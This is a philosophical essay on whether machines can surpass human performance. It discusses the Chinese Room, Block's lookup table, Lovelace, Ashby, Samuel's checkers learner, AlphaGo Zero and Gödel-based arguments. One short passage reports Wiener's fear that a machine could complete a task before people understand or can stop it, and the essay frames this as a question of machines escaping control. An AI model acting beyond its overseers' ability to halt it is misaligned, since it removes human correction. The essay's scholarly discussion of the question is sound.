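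These arguments have not settled the matter. Polger, a critic of multiple realisability, wrote in 2024 that it remained the mainstream view in the philosophy of mind, and he and Shapiro allow that some psychological capacities may well be multiply realised. Cao mainly doubts that the whole range of a brain's functions can be duplicated, but is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter to them. To beat us at one task, a machine needs only the properties that matter to that task.

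### Limits on both mechanisms

The critics are right that not every material would work, and defenders of the view that only the result counts should accept this. Speed and cost also matter in judging who performs better. A simulated brain that took a year to answer a question a person answers in a second would not have matched the person, even if the answers were identical.

But the fact that some materials won't work doesn't show that only ours will, or that ours work best. Steel and aluminium both make good corkscrews. To support even the weaker form of Premise 3, a critic would have to show that no mechanism does X better than the human one. The constraints on materials don't show this, because they apply to muscle and nerve too, and so limit what humans can do.

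A machine's mechanism can therefore greatly affect its performance, but an unfamiliar mechanism need not be worse. Babbage's wheels would have made his engine slow, and the remedy was to replace them with a different mechanism.

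## The view that some capacities depend on how they are produced

A calculating engine still calculates even if it is slow, but some philosophers think that understanding and feeling depend on what goes on inside a system, and not just on its answers. If so, Premise 3 ("only by M") is true of some mental capacities, and a system without the required process would lack them even if its answers were better.

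### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument for this view comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If we ask people whether he ate it, they infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a computer with the right program literally understands stories. Searle calls this claim "strong AI". He does not object to "weak AI", which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind.

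To test the strong claim, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the computer's job. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow the rules because they identify the symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program.

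Eventually the programmers become so good at writing rules, and Searle so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, as any English speaker would. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones.

Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, he does everything the computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't know a word of Chinese. He thinks this holds for any program, because a person could follow any set of rules about the shapes of symbols without learning what the symbols mean.

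### What the brain has, according to Searle

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He argues that a program lacks the brain's "causal powers", by which he means the brain's ability to produce states that are about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the rain. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Searle considers it a biological product, like milk, but allows that brains with a different chemistry, such as those of Martians, might produce it too. He compares this to whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll, a question only research can answer.

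For Searle, then, the M in the argument from mechanism is whatever it is about neurons that produces understanding, rather than the neurons themselves. This makes Premise 3 almost true by definition, and Searle calls it trivial that anything with intentionality must have powers equal to the brain's. Premise 2, that the machine lacks M, is now the difficult premise.

At most, the Chinese Room shows that a program does not supply understanding by itself. A computer is also a physical object with causal powers of its own, which the thought experiment does not address. Searle points out that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and says that these are the wrong kind of stuff to understand anything. He may well be right about toilet paper, but he gives no independent argument for it, and the same may not hold for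 silicon chips.

### The systems reply

Researchers at Berkeley replied to Searle that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. On their view, the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't.

Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

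That last step doesn't follow. A whole can lack a property that one of its parts has, just as a car isn't round although its wheels are. Searle considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that they are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows only that. The man will say he has no idea what the symbols mean if we ask him in English, but he will give a sensible answer about hamburgers if we ask him in Chinese.

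Searle's stronger objection is to ask why anyone should believe that the second subsystem understands Chinese. The only evidence is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. So the systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands Chinese, but it doesn't prove that the room does.

Many people's intuition that a man and some bits of paper could not together understand anything may be unreliable. Block reports a thought experiment by the philosopher William Lycan, who imagines shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's sensory cortex. From there, it might seem absurd that the molecules bouncing around him amounted to anyone's experience, and yet they would. Block, whose own example Lycan was criticising, grants that this changes our intuitions, but thinks that an example in which one person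 carries out every step avoids the problem. Block also disagrees with Searle, and thinks that some systems run by people shuffling symbols would be intelligent, provided that the causal relations among the system's states mirrored those among our mental states.

Others argued that the program needs a body. If a computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, they said, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied that even if some of the symbols entering the room came from a camera and some of those leaving it moved a robot's legs, the person inside could be unaware of this and would still only be matching shapes.

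Another suggestion was to simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The right answers come out, but Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He says the simulation copies the wrong thing, because it reproduces the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to produce mental states.

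### Simulation and duplication

A simulation represents a process but does not duplicate it. A computer model of photosynthesis, for example, makes no sugar. Searle remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of a rainstorm to drench us. He asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

An artificial heart duplicates the function of a natural one, though it is made of different materials, because it pumps actual blood. A computer model of a heart does not pump blood, however accurate it is.

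To simulate addition is also to do it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator does add and multiply numbers. If we ask it for 27 + 15, it returns 42, and that answer is as genuine as any other calculator's. The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws a similar line in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that we can be sure simulating something also produces it only if computation is enough for that thing. Computation is enough for addition but not for rain, which has to be made of water.

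Chess is like adding in that a simulation can achieve the real result. If a program simulating a chess player announces a legal move that gives checkmate, it has given checkmate. Seth agrees that computers play chess, or at least a version of it, even if they lack a humanlike understanding of the game. Searle is stricter about words because he thinks a computer that types "4" has no idea that "4" means 4, but he too grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities".

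Whether a machine has proved a theorem also doesn't depend on how the machine works, as long as proving means producing a proof. A proof is a series of statements, each of which is an accepted starting point or follows from earlier statements by accepted rules. A program that prints such a series has produced a proof, and mathematicians can check it without knowing where it came from. If proving also requires seeing why the theorem is true, it partly involves understanding, and it is less clear whether the mechanism matters.

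People disagree about understanding because they disagree about what kind of thing it is. A teacher tests whether a student understands long division by setting new problems and asking for explanations. Perhaps understanding long division is just the ability to solve the problems and give the explanations, in which case a machine that can do both understands it. For Searle, however, these successes are only evidence of understanding, and learning how the system produced them can outweigh that evidence. He agrees that if we met a robot that behaved just like us, we would find it irresistible to believe it had a mind, but he thinks we would drop that belief if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

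Feeling is an even harder case because no outward result defines it. People can hide pain or fake it. Functionalists can point to effects inside the system, such as the wish for relief, but their opponents reply that something could have all the causes and effects of pain and still feel nothing. Each of us can directly observe only our own feelings, so neither side can settle the matter with an example the other would accept.

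### Block's lookup table

Block's 1981 argument is more persuasive than Searle's because it rules out only one way of producing intelligent behaviour, whereas Searle's is meant to rule out every program. Block argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

Block asks us to imagine a large team of programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which one party makes only sensible remarks. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a very simple machine. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue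 this way for an hour without working out any of its replies.

The machine could hold a brilliant conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. A machine identical to the first that came about by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary, so the first machine's lack of intelligence isn't due to its having human authors.

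Such a table would be impossibly large. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

The table can be smaller if it stores only one reply to each thing the person might say. With 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks, it needs 10¹⁵ replies. At about 100 characters each, these would take up roughly 100 million gigabytes, which a very large data centre could hold. But the right reply to a second remark depends on the first, so the table needs 10³⁰ replies for the second turn, far more than all the world's computers could store. By the sixth turn it needs 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if a person had only a million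 things to say at each turn, the table would need more replies than there are atoms by the fourteenth turn.

Block does not see this as a problem, because the argument is about what intelligence is. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers, a machine that had this capacity without being intelligent would be a counterexample, even if nobody could ever build it. Block also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the vocabulary to 850 words, but admits that they only postpone the explosion in its size.

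One could repair the definition by requiring the system to give its answers without such an explosion. Block reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett favoured this repair, and replies that it concedes the point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. Block's reply seems right. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its verbal behaviour rather than in its inner process. But the programmers could, in principle, revise the table's answers to remove whatever revealed that lack.

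The size of the table matters, however, when we judge actual machines. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose cannot be retrieving every answer from a list, because no such list would fit in the universe. It must be working out at least some of its answers from a much smaller store. Good performance over a wide enough range is therefore strong evidence against pure retrieval, though it isn't part of the definition of intelligence. A perfect score on a short exam with predictable questions is much weaker evidence, because a table of the answers would be small and easy to build.

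Block's reason for disqualifying the machine would apply to people too. Someone with a photographic memory could recite lines supplied by a team of philosophers and appear to be a brilliant philosopher.

### Biology and consciousness

Recent versions of the view are mainly about consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle wrote in 2010 that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism, the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He means by consciousness that it feels like something to be the system, and he distinguishes this from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

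Seth's main opponents believe that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. They ask us to imagine replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, which would leave the person's behaviour unchanged. It seems unlikely that replacing any one cell would end the person's consciousness, and strange that consciousness could fade while the person went on talking as before. So the finished silicon brain would presumably be conscious.

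Block objects that the argument from replacing neurons with silicon parts assumes its conclusion, since if consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material would change it. Seth adds that the silicon parts may be impossible to make. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals depend partly on their own metabolism. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, which computers do not. Seth suspects that conscious experience is rooted in this work of staying alive, because the brain regulates the body by making predictions about it, and we experience some of these predictions as emotions. He presents this as a reason to doubt that computers could be conscious, not as proof that they can't be.

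Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes roles, which are patterns of causes and effects, from realisers, which are the physical processes that fill them. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, summarises Block as proposing that consciousness may require the biological realisers beneath the brain's computations. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block for the podcast Mindscape, says that despite the paper's title, Block is open to a different chemistry doing the same sort of work.

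The blog post then gives a functionalist reply. It asks what problem the special biological ingredient would solve, and how we would know when we had found it. It also argues that any realiser has a functional role of its own. If a chemical matters to consciousness because of what it does in the brain, a functionalist can add that function to the list that a machine must reproduce. This is a good reply, but if Cao is right about how many jobs the brain's chemistry does at once, the list will be long, and functionalists may end up with a theory that only something very like a brain can satisfy.

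Biological naturalists still need to say which property of living things matters and why. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that a physical difference between a simulated process and a biological one doesn't by itself show that consciousness needs biology. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100, but such forecasts are of little help here because whether they are right depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

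### Perfect answers without understanding

Even if Searle is right that the room understands nothing, its answers are as good as a native speaker's, because he built that into the example. His argument is also compatible with the programmers writing better rules, so that the room answers more accurately than any Chinese speaker. Block's table could likewise contain wittier replies than anyone could think of on the spot. Searle and Block both argue that the machine lacks a mental state or quality, but neither gives a reason to expect worse answers.

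The same is true of most of what Seth and Block say about consciousness. Block distinguishes the feeling of an experience from access consciousness, his term for information being available for reasoning, deciding and reporting. He told Carroll that machines may come to have access consciousness without feeling anything. Access to the information would be enough for most tasks.

Some capacities are exceptions because the mental state is part of what we want. Someone who turns to a friend for sympathy usually wants the friend to feel something as well as say the right words. If machines feel nothing, they cannot surpass us at sympathising in this sense, though they might still be better at comforting people.

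Seth raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on features of living matter that no computer can simulate well enough. He calls this suggestion "more provocative" than his main argument. Unlike Searle's claim, it concerns how well machines can perform. If it is true, computers will keep failing at some tasks however much they improve at others, and we can look for those tasks.

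## The view that a machine cannot exceed the people who make and use it

Some people doubt that machines can surpass us, whatever the machines are made of, because people design and use them. Some argue that a machine can give back only what its maker put in, and so cannot do better than its maker. Others accept that the results may be better but credit them to the user, just as they credit the carpenter, not the hammer, with driving in a nail.

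### What Lovelace wrote and how Turing replied

The mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the claim that a machine cannot exceed its makers. In her 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

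Lovelace's notes also suggest that the engine could outdo us. She cites about 295 coefficients, numbers that describe small disturbances in the moon's orbit. Several astronomers had calculated them, and for 14 of them the results differed even in whether the number was positive or negative. Of the rest, only 101 agreed exactly. Lovelace thought that most errors in astronomical work came from the calculating, and that the engine would remove this source of error entirely. She also saw that the engine could solve a problem nobody had worked out before, as long as we know which operations to order.

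Lovelace's engine could be more accurate than any astronomer and still originate nothing. A maker who knows how to do long multiplication but sometimes makes mistakes can build a machine that doesn't. Her remark is a stronger objection to machines surpassing us when we don't know the procedure. Nobody can write down instructions for playing better chess than anyone has ever played, and it is hard to see how a machine could follow instructions that nobody can give.

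Turing answered that a machine might learn. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines Lovelace knew of gave her no reason to expect this, but her lack of evidence does not show that machine learning is impossible. He added that if any discrete-state machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could have learned too, given enough storage and speed, because it could have imitated that machine.

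Turing also considered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something a teacher taught them. To the complaint that machines never take us by surprise, he answered that they surprised him all the time, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This answer is not very convincing by itself, since being surprised through carelessness does not show that the machine did anything new. But Turing then identified the mistaken assumption behind this complaint, that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

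The claim that a machine can do only "what its maker put in" is ambiguous. Someone who programs the rules of chess into a computer has in one sense put in the best move for every position, because the rules determine it, but the programmer doesn't know most of those moves. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions, makers put in far more than they know, and the claim doesn't limit the machine to its maker's ability. If it covers only what the maker knows, the claim does set that limit, but we need a reason to believe it.

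Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the search for a good child program with evolution, with changes to the program corresponding to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

### Ashby's chess player

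In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could develop a better strategy than its designer could give it. He set aside machines that win by brute calculation, because a machine that merely examines more moves than its designer might still be using the designer's strategy. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected writings, connects his question with the argument from design for the existence of God, which takes it as self-evident that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it.

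In Ashby's answer, the machine varies its way of playing at random. The variations come from a source such as electrical noise, so the designer doesn't have to think of them. Most will make the machine play worse, but a few will be improvements that the designer would have missed. The machine then plays games and keeps the variations that win. Which ones win depends on the game and the opponents, not on the designer's judgment. Each game therefore gives the machine information that the designer did not have, and after enough games its strategy can be better than the designer's. Anyone who says that the machine's skill must come from a designer must count its environment as part of the designer, as the editor's introduction does.

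A made-up example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to bring the queen out early, and the designer gets 12 of them right. The machine starts with the designer's strategy, reverses one choice at random, plays 400 games against its previous version, and keeps the change if it wins at least 211. Assume there are no draws, and that the new version has a 55% chance of winning each game if the change corrects a wrong choice and a 45% chance if it spoils a right one. The machine will then keep about 83% of the good changes and about one in a thousand of the bad ones.

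At first, 8 of the 20 possible changes are improvements, so the machine tries one every 2.5 attempts on average. When only one wrong choice is left, finding it takes 20 attempts on average. Adding up all eight stages gives

20/8 + 20/7 + 20/6 + … + 20/1 ≈ 54 attempts,

or about 65 if we allow for the improvements that the test misses. That is some 26,000 games, which a computer can play without anyone watching. If each correction multiplies the odds of winning by 55/45, the final version beats the designer's strategy in about five games out of six. The designer need never find out which eight choices were wrong.

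The example is an easy case for the machine because each choice helps or hurts independently of the others. If nothing improved until all 20 were right, the machine would have to search among 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, with no sign of whether it was getting closer. Ashby later gave a more extreme comparison, with a thousand components and a hundred possibilities for each. That makes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any machine to try. If the machine can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems probably lie in between, and Ashby thought chess unusually awkward because moving one piece by one square can completely change the value of a position.

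### The intelligence amplifier

Ashby made that comparison in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he also replies to the critic who believes that a machine can do no more than its designer. He suggests that medieval engineers must often have reasoned that no machine could give out more work than a man put in, so no machine could amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running. This does not break the law of conservation of energy, because the process has two stages. The stoker uses his own energy only to lift the coal, and the burning coal supplies the energy that turns the wheels.

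Ashby thinks solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones, and that this selection can happen in two stages. For example, a gardener selects a sieve, and the sieve then separates out the stones. Ashby measures selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, he has made a one-bit selection. His secretary then has to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit selection has led to a much larger one that he did not make himself.

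Ashby had already built a machine that works this way, the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and was designed to keep all four needles steady in the middle. When someone disturbed the connections, the machine tried new settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until the needles settled. Ashby supplied the stock and the test for success but did not foresee which combinations would pass.

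This seems a sound reply to the critic, but bits are a poor measure of intelligence. The secretary's 15.6-bit selection requires only knowing the alphabet, and many one-bit decisions are much harder. An amplifier also needs a way to recognise a good answer, which was easy with four needles. Ashby also hoped to use the method on social problems, such as how to organise a country so that it had fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. A machine could test its proposals only on the country itself, which would be slow and dangerous, or on a model of the country, which might be wrong.

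### Samuel's checkers program

Ashby had said that a machine could outdo its designer, and a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) soon did. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote the program and reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program.

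The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up a set of terms. Each term measured a feature of the position, such as which side had more pieces, and was multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 other terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not know how much weight each term should have, or even whether it should count for or against a position. He had also tried and failed to define some of the ideas that checkers experts seemed to use.

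To find the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. At each turn Alpha compared the score it had given a position with the score it reached by looking further ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the terms that had counted in favour of the position probably deserved more weight, and if it gave a lower one, they probably deserved less. Beta kept its weights fixed during a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, and if Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. In an early series of 28 games, the program's play improved from extremely poor to better than average. But its learning was erratic, and bad play by an opponent often led to bad adjustments until Samuel changed how the program adjusted the weights.

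Beating Samuel was much easier than beating a master. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay the masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless gave people the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. But the claim that no machine can do better than its maker does not depend on how well the masters play.

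### Wiener and Samuel disagree

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew on programs like Samuel's to argue that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. The checkers programs, he wrote, were clumsy in the endgame but showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they gave to different parts of their strategy. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, but thought that this level might keep rising.

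Wiener found this alarming because a machine that works much faster than we do may finish a task before we understand its method, and by then it may be too late to stop it.

Samuel published a refutation in the journal *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he insists that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

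Samuel wrote this after his own program had learned to outplay him. But he was writing about will and intention, and he could consistently hold that the program's goal of winning was really his own, even though he could not have found its moves. If we take his sentence to be about skill, his own experiment counts against it, because the program beat him using weights that he didn't know and so could not have put in.

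Samuel (1981) still rejected Wiener's fears more than twenty years later, complaining of his "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". But he also wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain and much more reliable, and he predicted that they would take over many tasks once thought to be ours alone. The two men therefore largely agreed that machines could outperform us, but disagreed about whether they could escape our control.

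Controlling a machine is easily confused with outperforming it. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already granted that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, and added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. Doing so would show that the designer controls the machine, but not that the designer plays better chess.

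### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel gave his program a list of things to look for on the board, so one could still say that it rearranged human knowledge of checkers. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, had much less human knowledge to rearrange. It plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. An earlier version, AlphaGo, trained on thousands of games between human players before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

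AlphaGo Zero's main part is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero uses the network to explore how the game might continue, concentrating on the most promising moves. The move it chooses after this search is usually better than the one the network first rated highest. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its forecasts better match who actually won. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. This is more efficient than trying random changes and keeping the winners, but here too the information about what works comes from the results of games and not from the designers' knowledge of Go.

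After three days of training and about 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It used less computing power than its opponent, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. A larger version that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, a predecessor much stronger than the one that beat Lee, by 89 games to 11.

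People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the design of its network, its method of learning and the aim of winning. They did not give it a strategy, and no one at DeepMind could have given it the strategy it learned, because no human knew how to play that well. We don't find it puzzling when a coach trains a sprinter to run faster than the coach ever did.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from results, because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Learning to run a hospital or write a good novel this way is much harder, because the results come slowly and people disagree about which are good. If people have to judge the results, the machine may get no better than their judgement allows. It could still surpass them at the task itself, since judging is often easier than doing. Most people can tell which of two singers is better without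 being able to sing like either.

### Sums and hammers

None of this refutes the claim about users, which doesn't deny that the results are better. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued for a version of it in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). On his view, we do sums with computers, just as we drive nails with hammers, and the computers do not really do sums themselves. The symbols inside a calculator stand for numbers because we use them that way, and they mean nothing to the calculator. For Dretske, a system does arithmetic only if what its symbols mean to it helps to explain what it does with them.

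If adding only meant producing the right total, a calculator would add, so Dretske must mean something stricter by it. His comparison with a hammer fits a pocket calculator fairly well, since the user chooses each number and operation, much as a carpenter guides each blow. It fits less well when a system selects its own intermediate steps. For example, a user might ask a program to prove a theorem. The program selects which simpler results to prove first, drops the ones that lead nowhere, and eventually prints a proof that the user could not have found. The user guides none of these steps after making the request.

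One way to find out where the skill lies is to keep the tool and change the user. A carpenter and a beginner will get very different results from the same hammer. If two people who have never played Go take turns relaying AlphaGo Zero's moves in a game against a champion, it won't matter which of them is at the board. The games are no evidence that either of them can play, just as Block's Jones didn't show he could play chess by copying grandmasters' brilliant moves. Many uses of computers fall between these extremes. A skilled user asks better questions and notices more of the mistakes, so the skill belongs partly to the user and partly to the computer.

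Dretske could reply that choosing its own steps doesn't make a machine's symbols mean anything to it. A garden sieve separates stones from soil without knowing what a stone is. That reply seems right, and nothing in AlphaGo Zero's results shows that it knows it is playing a game. But the reply concerns who or what does the arithmetic, not how well it is done. A hammer drives nails much better than a fist, even if the carpenter gets all the credit. Anyone who gives the user all the credit for a computer's results must still accept that a person with a computer can do things that no person can do without one.

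### Who signs the proof

Suppose a program finds a proof that its user could not have found, and the user wants to publish it. The paper could list the user, the company that built the program, or the program itself as the author.

Each of these choices has some merit. A human author can answer for mistakes and explain the proof to others. A company can also take responsibility, and it paid for the work. Naming the program tells readers most directly where the proof came from. But none of these reasons depends on whether a mathematician could have found the proof unaided, so people could agree about that and still disagree about whose name to print.

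Turing expected his critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act of his own mind and the machine deserved no credit. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

Credit doesn't always go to the better performer in more familiar cases either. The owner of a winning racehorse collects the prize money, although the horse is the faster runner. Similarly, a program might deserve no credit for a proof even if it found every step. To learn whether it did better than human mathematicians, we would have to compare its results, time and cost with what they had achieved without it.

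## The view that machines have limits that human minds do not

A machine that outplays its designer may still face problems that no machine can solve. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to show that, because of what machines are, there are problems they cannot solve but human minds can. If one of these arguments worked, it would give us a reason to believe Premise 3 ("only by M") for the tasks it covers. But the limit would have to apply to machines and not to us, and restrict the results machines can get. Showing that no machine can copy the human mind would not be enough, since a machine can win at chess without copying how humans think.

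### Descartes and the universal instrument

René Descartes accepted in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that machines could beat people at particular things. He remarked that a clock made only of wheels and springs measures time more accurately than we can with all our wisdom. But he thought two tests would always distinguish a machine from a person. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not vary its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Second, it might do some things as well as any of us, or better, but it would fail at others.

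Descartes concluded that no machine could act in every situation as our reason lets us act. He called this morally impossible, meaning impossible for practical purposes. He argued that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and that life presents too many situations for any machine to have enough arrangements. He described reason, by contrast, as a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation.

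Descartes was right that there are too many possible situations for a machine to have a separate arrangement of parts for each. Block's table of conversations is too large to build for the same reason. But Descartes was wrong to assume that every task needs its own arrangement. A clockmaker would have to rebuild a clock to make it do anything else, but a programmable computer, as Turing pointed out, can do the work of many different machines if someone gives it the right programs. The same computer can calculate a payroll and play chess without being rebuilt.

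Descartes could reply that each task still needs its own program, so the special arrangements have only moved from the gears into the software. This would have been fair for most of the history of computing, since a payroll program can't play chess. It is much less convincing now that programs learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though it trained a separate network for each. A large language model can discuss a contract, write a poem and correct a computer program without any change to its network. It also gives sensible answers to sentences that nobody has written before, as Descartes's first test required.

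It is still reasonable to ask whether one machine could cope with everything life presents. But if none could, that would rule out only a machine that equals us at everything. Descartes had already granted that machines might outdo us at many individual tasks.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used a mathematical theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that machines have a limit that human minds do not. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

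Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, which in effect states "this system contains no proof of G". Suppose the system contained a proof of G. Checking a proof is arithmetic on code numbers, so the system could also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the denial of G. The system would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true.

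Lucas argued from this as follows.

Premise 1: A machine that does mathematics works by fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system.

Premise 2: If that system is consistent, the machine cannot prove the system's G.

Premise 3: A human mathematician can see that G is true.

Conclusion: No machine has all the mathematical ability of a human being.

Penrose went further and conjectured that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not of a kind that an ordinary computer could carry out.

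The difficulty is in Lucas's third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. Putnam observed in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. The human has an advantage only if they also know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas needs the same confidence about a machine that can prove everything a human mathematician can. To know that such a machine is consistent, we would have to know that our own mathematical reasoning is. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if our reasoning did match some consistent machine's, we could not prove that machine consistent, and we would have no advantage over it.

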